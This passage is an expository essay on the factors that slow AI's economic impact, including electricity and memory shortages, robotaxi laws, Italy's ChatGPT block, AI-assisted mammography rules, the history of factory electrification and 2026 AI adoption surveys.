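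Prices have also moved in both directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run. Which trend matters depends on the milestone. If today's best model is already good enough, p will fall quickly. If the milestone needs a model that doesn't exist yet, that model may be expensive to run when it first appears, and efficiency gains will lower its cost only after that.

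The notation from the start also separates two kinds of efficiency. Better chips belong to w, the outside conditions, because they run the same model on less power. A smaller model that matches the old one is a new m. Li gives an example of the first kind in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to running agents. So even if the model is held fixed, N should rise faster than the electricity supply as hardware improves.

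### Memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and is scarce. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply, by value, in 2025. They therefore have little room to increase their share.

Agents make the shortage worse because they repeatedly reread their instructions and earlier steps, and the processed text is kept in memory so that the chip doesn't have to recompute it each time. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on the service OpenRouter, while people used 1.4 trillion. Much of the agents' total was text they had already seen.

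With M for the available memory and μ for the memory each worker-equivalent needs, the estimate becomes

N = min(P / p, M / μ).

The limits set by memory and electricity look fairly close together. At 33 watts each, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents in Li and Bye's estimate would draw about 62 GW. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will draw an average of 53 GW in 2030. Chips made by the end of 2027 could therefore use more power than the agency expects all those data centres to use three years later. The gap may be smaller, because real chips are idle some of the time and the allowance for cooling is a guess. But if both forecasts are roughly right, easing the memory shortage would leave many operators with chips they couldn't yet power.

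### Whether energy decides if or only when

A shortage of electricity in data centres is more likely to delay most impact milestones than to prevent them permanently, because equipment makers can add factories, grid operators can build lines, and energy per task is falling quickly. In the growth example, the world with power for only half of AI's tasks grew at 7% a year because the shortage lasted the whole decade. If energy per task fell tenfold a year, the same supply would cover all those tasks within about four months, and the shortage would hardly affect average growth.

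A delay in power supply can still mean missing a milestone that is defined by a rate or a deadline. If power arrived slowly enough and efficiency stopped improving, the economy could end up just as rich without ever meeting Cotra's test of 20% growth, as in the forty-year case in the growth example. A milestone dated 2030 is easier to miss, because a data centre that needs a new transmission line might not be running by then even if construction began today.

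Energy could be a lasting constraint on work outside the data centre, because melting steel will not take a tenth as much energy next year, as processing text may. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% by 2035, largely because it expects the gains to come in knowledge-intensive services. If robots multiplied physical output several times over, energy demand would rise far more, and better chips would do little to reduce it.

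## The same AI system under different laws

A law can keep an AI system out of a job for as long as legislators want, whereas a power shortage eases as suppliers build lines and turbines. In the growth example, reserving tasks worth 20% of output for people made the AI miss the milestone. GATE and the simulations by Jones and Tonetti leave such laws out, so the best evidence about the laws' effects comes from cases in which one system has been subject to several sets of rules.

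### Permission to drive

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In June 2026, when it served ten cities, it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars.

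In the United States, federal standards cover the design of a car, while states decide who or what may drive it. Some cities add rules of their own. California splits the decision between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Waymo went through these steps:

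1. In October 2018 the DMV gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).
2. In July 2019 the commission let Waymo carry passengers with an employee behind the wheel, as Crowe reported in *Waymo self-driving cars OK’d to carry passengers in California* (2019).
3. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) issued a deployment permit, which allowed Waymo to charge the public for its services. Commercial passenger rides still needed the commission's approval.
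4. In August 2023 the commission voted to approve Waymo's application for a passenger service with no driver, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* (2023) had proposed.

The final approval came about four years and nine months after the first driverless test permit. Waymo was also improving its software during those years, so the law doesn't account for all of the wait. California has since made its requirements more explicit. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* describes rules that require the maker of a driverless car to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one, and to submit a "structured safety case", meaning an organised argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

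New York has no equivalent series of steps. State law requires a human driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel at all times, according to Khalifeh's *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (2026). The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group for employers, says that the other 49 states already allow hands-free driving. A company can test self-driving cars in New York City if it gets a state permit, pays $5,000 a year for a city permit, and keeps an operator in the car ready to take over, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. But the city's taxi commission doesn't allow self-driving cars to work as taxis, so successful testing doesn't lead to a licence. Waymo's test permit lasted six months and expired in March 2026.

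The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, tried to change this in January 2026 with a plan to let places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each participating company. She withdrew it in February after opposition from unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group, as Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. Two state legislators introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. On November 12, a council committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis, according to Bash (2026) in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

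| Place | What the law requires | Waymo's driverless rides |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits from two state agencies | About 357,000 a week in September 2026 |
| New York City | A human driver with a hand on the wheel; no self-driving taxis | None |
| Rest of New York State | A human driver with a hand on the wheel | None |
| Washington, D.C. | No law allowing driverless taxis | None |

Suppose a state reaches an impact milestone when people there take 100,000 driverless taxi rides a week. California has more than three times that many, according to the regulator's data summarised in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). New York has none, and would still have none if Waymo's software were twice as good.

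The law can also affect the car itself. Tesla markets its Cybercab as a taxi without a steering wheel and launched it in six cities in Texas and Florida at the start of September. At about the same time, journalists in New York saw Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a person behind it.

### What the law doesn't explain

Waymo's 14 cities are in seven states. Few of the other 43 states have anything like New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule, so such rules can't explain why Waymo is absent from most of them. State law also can't explain differences within a state. Bloomberg puts Waymo's fleet at more than 300 cars in Austin but only a little over 50 in Houston, both in Texas.

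Weather is one likely reason. Denver is the only one of the 14 cities with heavy snow every winter, and Waymo opened there only in September 2026, with a few dozen cars. It hasn't yet carried public passengers there for a full winter. New York also gets snow, so even if the state repealed its law, Waymo might still be off the road on some days.

Cost is another limit. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, and the company pays for those miles too. Fleet size also limits what a change in the law could do. New York City has about 180,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers. If one driverless car, working day and night, could do the work of three drivers, replacing them all would take 60,000 cars, about 17 times Waymo's estimated national fleet. Waymo could start in New York once the law allowed it, but it would need years to build enough cars to transform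 the city's taxi trade.

Mapping seems to matter less once a service is running. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area in one week.

Legal and technical limits are sometimes hard to separate. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, explains that a California permit for driving without a safety driver covers the area and conditions that the operator identifies. These limits are legally binding, but they partly reflect what the company thinks its cars can do.

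Popa writes that Waymo is absent from New York for political rather than technical reasons. The political obstacle is clear, but nobody can be sure that there is no technical one. The law requires an operator in every test car, so Waymo has never been able to show that its cars can handle Manhattan without one. A restriction on an AI system's use can therefore also leave people unsure what it can do.

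Safety evidence from elsewhere only partly fills this gap. Waymo says its cars crash and injure pedestrians less often than human drivers do nationally. That comparison is observational, and Waymo chooses its cities and streets, while the national figures include icy rural roads and drunk drivers. Jefferson also cites a Johns Hopkins analysis that found safety data across the industry still limited and inconsistent. Waymo has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, and the federal road safety agency is investigating a case in which one struck a child near a school in California. A cautious legislator could find Waymo's overall record encouraging and still want a comparison with human drivers on the same streets.

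### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A government can keep a taxi off its streets more easily than it can keep a chatbot off its citizens' computers. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. This was close to a natural experiment, because for about four weeks the same model was blocked in Italy but legal in Austria and France.

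Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, studied the effect on programmers. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which timestamps every public action. Their method compares changes:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

Subtracting the second difference removes anything that affected all the countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

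Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. They found that the block halved the chance of a programmer publishing a release (a finished version of some software) on the first two working days. The effect disappeared over the next three working days. But programmers published releases on only about 2% of days, on average. The other three measures of activity showed no clear change, and there was also no clear change among programmers who listed no employer or other organisation.

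Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users and four working days on either side of the block, and added Spain to the comparison group. This time they found no significant effect on overall output, but the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (resolved a bug report or similar request) on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

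The results differed by users' experience, measured by the age of their accounts. Among less experienced users, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 10% for the first two working days, and then the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. More experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners lost time finding the mistakes. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

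The later paper is better evidence, so the claim that the block halved programmers' output should be dropped. The paper still covers only a few days, and account age is a crude measure of skill. It also can't show what a ban on all AI coding tools would do, because rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the block.

Many Italians also seem to have looked for ways round the block. According to the 2023 paper, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week, although ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that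 someone used one, and many employers forbid them on office computers.

The Italian law changed w, the outside conditions, but not the model. Measured output barely moved because programmers had legal substitutes and could easily evade the rule by using a VPN to appear to be outside Italy. New York's taxi law has a much larger effect because a taxi has to be physically present to carry passengers, so people in Manhattan can't get around the law by using a taxi in Phoenix.

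### The second reader of a mammogram

A law can also allow an AI system but still require the work it might have saved. In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an alternative. In the AI group, software gave every examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

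The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received a clear result. Doctors later found cancers between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the other (HealthDay, 2026). The difference is about 11 women in a group of 53,000 and could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

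Better detection and less work are separate impacts, and rules about double reading mostly affect the second. If a screening programme must have two doctors read every mammogram, it can still use the software to mark suspicious areas, but it can't let one doctor read the low-risk cases alone. The programme might then reach a milestone based on cancers detected, but it would not reach one based on labour saved. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for AI to replace. The Swedish trial doesn't measure how much AI would add there, because two readers checked the mammograms in its comparison group.

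Liability could have a similar effect even without a double-reading rule. Suppose the software rates a mammogram as low risk and the only radiologist who reads it misses a tumour. The patient's lawyer would ask why nobody else looked. If a court considers two readers normal good practice, the hospital could lose the case even though its system finds more cancers on average. An official guideline accepting AI-based sorting would reduce that risk, and so might a contract in which the software company shared it. According to ecancer, the researchers think their findings could justify introducing AI into screening programmes, particularly where radiologists are scarce. Health authorities, insurers and courts will have to agree before the trial changes how many radiologists a clinic needs.

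### Delay and prevention

Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe regulation as one of many "speed limits" on how quickly a new AI capability has an economic impact. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use the term more precisely. In their mathematical model, a regulator can limit how much a technology grows in each period or the level it may ever reach. They favour a speed limit that changes as the regulator learns, because some dangers become visible only through use and others only with time.

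A law delays a milestone if the scale of use it allows eventually reaches the scale the milestone requires, and prevents the milestone if the allowed scale stays below that level forever. Suppose a city lets companies add 500 driverless taxis a year, starting from none. A milestone of 5,000 taxis would arrive in year ten at the earliest. But a milestone that requires the fleet to reach 5,000 and still be growing by 20% a year would never arrive, because adding 500 taxis to 5,000 is growth of only 10%. So a law that only slows deployment can, like a power shortage, prevent a milestone defined by a rate.

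California's taxi rules are a delay, since they specify what a company must do to get a permit. Italy's block turned out to be one too. New York's law looks more like prevention, but a legislature can repeal it in any session, so a forecaster should treat it as a delay of unknown length. If the chance of repeal is q each year, the chance that the ban is still in force after n years is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

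The ban has a 35% chance of lasting ten years if q is 10%, and about a 3% chance if q is 30%. Two forecasters who agree entirely about Waymo's software could still disagree about New York in 2036 if they chose different values of q.

### Does competition wear restrictions down?

Large gains from AI are an argument for setting q high. A state that bans a profitable use of AI loses business to states that allow it, companies spend money to change the law, and voters see the technology working elsewhere. On this view, most bans will end within a few years, and regulation hardly affects AI's long-run impact.

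The spread of driverless taxis partly supports this. Waymo went from a driverless test programme in Phoenix in 2017 to public service in 14 cities in 2026. Even New York's governor briefly wanted to allow its service in the state. Waymo now funds a New York campaign group, A Better Road Forward, whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. Some disability advocates also support allowing driverless taxis, because human drivers sometimes refuse blind passengers with service dogs.

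But attempts to loosen the law failed in both New York and Washington in 2026, even though driverless taxis had operated in other cities for years. One reason is that a taxi ride is a local service. Someone who needs to cross Manhattan can't buy the ride in Phoenix, so New York loses little business to Arizona by banning driverless cars. Competition between states should be much stronger for work that can move, such as software development or drug design.

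Opposition can also grow with the gains, because the ability to replace 180,000 drivers would make a technology both valuable to its owner and alarming to the drivers. In October, Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor of Washington, argued that the city shouldn't rush to legalise driverless cars during a jobs crisis, and cited the jobs she expected AI to displace, as Prince Of Petworth reported in *JLG* (2026). If AI threatened many occupations at once, the workers in them might form a larger coalition than taxi drivers can.

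Competition between companies doesn't always favour deregulation either. Customers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, but in New York an Uber-backed drivers' group helped defeat Hochul's plan.

Waymo may not have tried very hard yet. It spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $16 billion it raised in February. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million over the same period promoting a change to car insurance law, and won that change. A larger campaign by Waymo might succeed, so one defeat in each city is weak evidence that the bans will last for decades. It is stronger evidence that they won't disappear as soon as the technology works somewhere else. The same caution applies to the law in the growth example, since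 most work in medicine, courts and schools is as local as taxi service.

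## How fast factories adopted electric motors and workplaces adopt AI

Even where the law allows an AI system and there is enough power to run it, people usually have to change how they work before it makes much difference. In the best-known study of this kind of delay, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. He compared computers with the electrification of American factories, where the large productivity gains came about forty years after the first motors.

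### Replacing the steam engine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

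Electric power came into these factories in three forms:

1. With line shaft drive, one large motor replaced the steam engine and everything else stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
2. With group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could stop one group while the others kept running.
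3. With unit drive, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Replacing the engine with one large motor gained little, because the factory kept the same shafts, belts and rows of machines. A mill could now use cheap power from a distant dam, but energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, according to Devine. Even group drive, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, would therefore have lowered total costs by less than 1%. Owners who switched to motors were often disappointed with the savings, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

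### A motor for every machine

Unit drive looked worse in terms of energy. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group. The benefit came from removing the shafts, which let owners arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying materials. Overhead cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, which made lighter, single-storey buildings practical. Managers could also alter one section without shutting down the rest.

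In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers who spoke at engineering meetings were probably the satisfied ones, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth several times the energy saving. An owner who put a motor in the basement of an old mill and left the shafts in place got almost none of this extra output.

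David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old mill costs 90 cents to run per yard of cloth. A new electric mill would cost 75 cents a yard to run, plus 20 cents a yard to pay for the building and machines. The old mill is already paid for, so its owner would spend 90 cents a yard by keeping it and 95 by replacing it. Someone without a mill would have to pay for a building either way, and would choose the electric mill. New factories therefore adopt the new layout first, while old ones keep running until they wear out or the gap in running costs is large enough to pay for replacing them.

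Factories adopted electric motors faster after about 1914 because electricity from the large regional utilities became much cheaper and, in the 1920s, conditions were good for building new factories. The table combines figures from David and Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
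| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David also showed algebraically why the largest gains should come late. Let d be the share of production that uses a new method and k the fraction of costs the method saves. Average cost is then 1 − kd, and productivity grows at the rate

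k × (dd/dt) / (1 − kd),

where dd/dt is the speed at which d is rising. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, d rises fastest when it reaches one half. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. With a saving of 30%, it peaks when about 54% of production has switched. American factories passed the halfway mark around 1919, just as the surge began.

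The surge had other causes besides motors. David and Wright give similar weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe. After it ended, industrial wages rose to 50% to 70% above their level of a decade earlier, relative to other prices, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. Ford's assembly line also spread in the same years. Evidence from individual factories does support a role for electricity. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron studied North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Better-managed firms may have electrified sooner, in which case the difference would overstate electricity's effect.

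The surge was also much smaller across the whole economy. David and Wright use estimates that show productivity rising by 76% in manufacturing over the decade but by only 22% in the private economy, or about 2% a year. The productivity test for transformative AI requires roughly 3% to 5% a year. The United States would therefore have missed it in the decade when electricity did most for American factories, even though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat electricity as a model of a transformative technology.

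### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make a delay like this look worse than it is. When a firm reorganises around a new technology, its staff spend time on training, redesigning procedures and fixing mistakes. Statisticians count these hours but usually don't count the results as investment, even though the firm benefits from them for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later.

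A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the first year of a reorganisation, ten of them stop producing to work on the new system. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, but this measure leaves out the better way of working that the firm has also produced. In the second year, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, but the true improvement on the original 100 units is at most 10%, and part of that is a return on the first year's effort.

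A simplified version of the accounting, with ordinary capital and labour held constant, is

measured growth − true growth = s_U g_U − s_I (g_I − g_Y).

Here s_I is the share of all output that is uncounted investment, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_Y is the growth rate of measured output. The stock of past uncounted investment earns a share s_U of income and grows at rate g_U. At first, the investment grows quickly and the stock is small and earns little, so the right-hand side is negative. Once the investment levels off and the stock is large, the right-hand side becomes positive.

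After adjusting for software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 4% over 13 years, so official growth was too low by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. An error of that size could hide a rise in productivity growth from 1% to 1.3%, but not growth of 20% a year. If AI's J-curve is of similar size, mismeasurement won't explain why Cotra's milestone has not arrived.

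The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse for poor results. The theory predicts disappointing productivity in the early years of heavy spending, but wasted spending would produce the same pattern. Only later data can distinguish the two.

### Four measures of AI adoption

Claims about how fast AI is spreading often confuse four quantities: how many people have used it, how many firms use it, how much of their work they use it for, and how much more they produce as a result. If people use AI during a fraction h of their working hours and get a fraction b more done in those hours, their overall output per hour rises by about h × b.

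In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that around 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply a productivity gain of about 25% during the hours people used AI. AI could therefore be widely used and substantially help its users, but still barely affect the economy.

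Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In late September and early October, 24.6% of businesses used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to a plot of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure is 40.7%, according to a chart in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

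These numbers don't form a continuous series with the bureau's older ones because the survey question changed. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the survey originally asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the new wording raised the figure to about 18%.

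The higher estimates cover different firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. This appears to refer to the Ramp AI Index, which is based on business payments recorded by Ramp, a corporate card company. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the index at 55.9% for September. It also describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) falls in between.

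| Source | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI for any function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, autumn 2026 |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more staff | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7%, October 2026 |
| Ramp AI Index | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that actively use AI | 69%, early 2026 |
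| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisations regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

None of these figures measures how extensively AI is used. A firm can count as a user if one manager uses a chatbot to edit an email. The table on electric motors does measure extent, because it gives their share of all driving power rather than the share of factories with at least one motor.

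Yotzov and colleagues did ask about depth, and found that more than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If everyone in a firm used it that much in a 40-hour week, h would be just under 4%, and with a b of 25%, output per hour would rise by about 0.9%. A manager could easily miss a gain that small over three years. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than 0.5% a year.

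The Census Bureau's figures on jobs are similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had decreased it. Firms can produce more with the same staff, so these figures are weaker evidence about output than about jobs.

### What happened to Danish workers who used chatbots

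Executives' impressions may be wrong, so payroll records are a useful check. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics agency to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The late 2024 round drew answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, as Kreitmeir and Raschky had compared Italian programmers with those elsewhere.

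Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, a Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and it ruled out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said the tools made them much more productive. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed how many people they employed either. Young workers' position in the occupations studied was worsening in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at firms that had adopted chatbots.

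About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs. Users were also more likely to have switched occupations, and those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

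Workers used chatbots much more where employers promoted them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. These employers may also have had keener staff to begin with, but the pattern resembles that in factories, where owners gained far more from electric motors if they changed the layout.

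Humlum and Vestergaard interpret their results as the early, low part of a J-curve. The study can't confirm this because it measures pay and hours, not output. If a marketing department wrote twice as many advertisements for the same salaries, the records wouldn't show it. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that reached both groups, such as a fall in prices. The records end in December 2024, so they show little about AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own.

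### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast of decades on how earlier technologies passed through invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try a product, and adaptation, when organisations and institutions change around it. Each stage has its own measure:

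- Benchmarks measure invention.
- Studies of how much a product helps its users measure innovation, such as an AI code editor.
- Surveys measure early adoption.
- Economic indicators measure adaptation.

On this view, surveys showing that most large companies use AI are weak evidence of how far adaptation has gone. Each stage also has its own limits on speed. A developer can release a model that succeeds at a task nine times in ten, but a product may need to succeed nearly every time. Training, reorganisation and law then add further delays. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from use, so slow adoption would also slow innovation.

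The limits are tightest where errors can kill people. The British magazine Prospect mentions two of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples. AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed in hospitals. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Developers can't find all of these in a laboratory, and putting a large fleet on the road at once to find them would be reckless. The safe way is to expand gradually, which takes time even if regulators are willing.

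Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the growth to any particular thing that radiologists do better than AI. If a job is more than its tasks, a growth model that adds up automated tasks will overestimate how quickly AI replaces workers.

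Health care in 2026 illustrates how a cautious industry can adopt AI quickly for paperwork and remain slow to trust it with diagnosis. In the census data, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, slightly more than the average for all industries. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, reports that health care organisations deployed AI at more than twice the rate of the broader economy, whereas electronic health records took ten years and $27 billion in federal incentives. Much of the use it describes is dictation and record-keeping, where a doctor can correct a mistake before it harms anyone. SAN's *Move fast and heal things?* reports that many of the tools now reaching American clinics neither improve care nor reduce costs. This pattern of adoption fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim only if the claim is about dangerous tasks rather than whole industries.

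Some critics accept much of this account. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that Kapoor and Narayanan use such points to play down AI's eventual impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan foresees AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's big decisions, and doubts that such a technology should be called normal. Neither objection shows that change will come sooner, but there are three better reasons to expect that it will.

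### Reasons to expect faster adoption

AI reaches people through devices they already own. A factory owner had to buy motors, wire the building and perhaps construct a new one, while an office worker can open a chatbot on an old laptop. In the Danish survey, two in five workers had used chatbots at work without encouragement from their employers, which supports this point. But easy access mainly speeds growth in the first two measures, the numbers of people and firms using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that access is not the same as integration, and the executives' average of 1.5 hours a week suggests that they were still right in early 2026.

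AI might also help with its own adoption, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. It can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, draft new procedures and train staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that introducing an AI system takes a company 24 months: 14 for software and data, 4 for training, and 6 for agreeing who is responsible and getting approval. If AI does the software and data work ten times as fast, the project takes 11.4 months. That is less than half as long, but 10 of those months are still needed for training, agreeing who is responsible and getting approval. In the Danish study, which covers the AI of 2024, integration and oversight were extra work for employees. Evidence that newer systems have reduced this work would considerably strengthen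 the case for rapid adoption.

The third reason is that new firms can organise themselves around AI from the beginning, because, like someone building a mill from nothing, they have no old equipment worth keeping. Some of the first factories to benefit from group drive were new ones, including a bicycle works built in Connecticut in 1897. Its workshops were in six wings, a layout that would have been awkward with shafts and belts. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, a sign that the same thing is happening in 2026.

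New firms still need time to win customers. If AI-based firms had 1% of an industry's sales and their share grew by 30% a year, they would take about 15 years to reach half. If their share doubled every year, they would take less than six. Such fast growth is plausible in software, where a company can serve a million more customers without opening another branch. It is harder in hospitals or banking, where a newcomer needs licences and the public's trust. Fast-growing rivals also give established firms a stronger reason to reorganise, so new firms could speed up adoption even in industries they never dominate.

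### How much faster than electricity?

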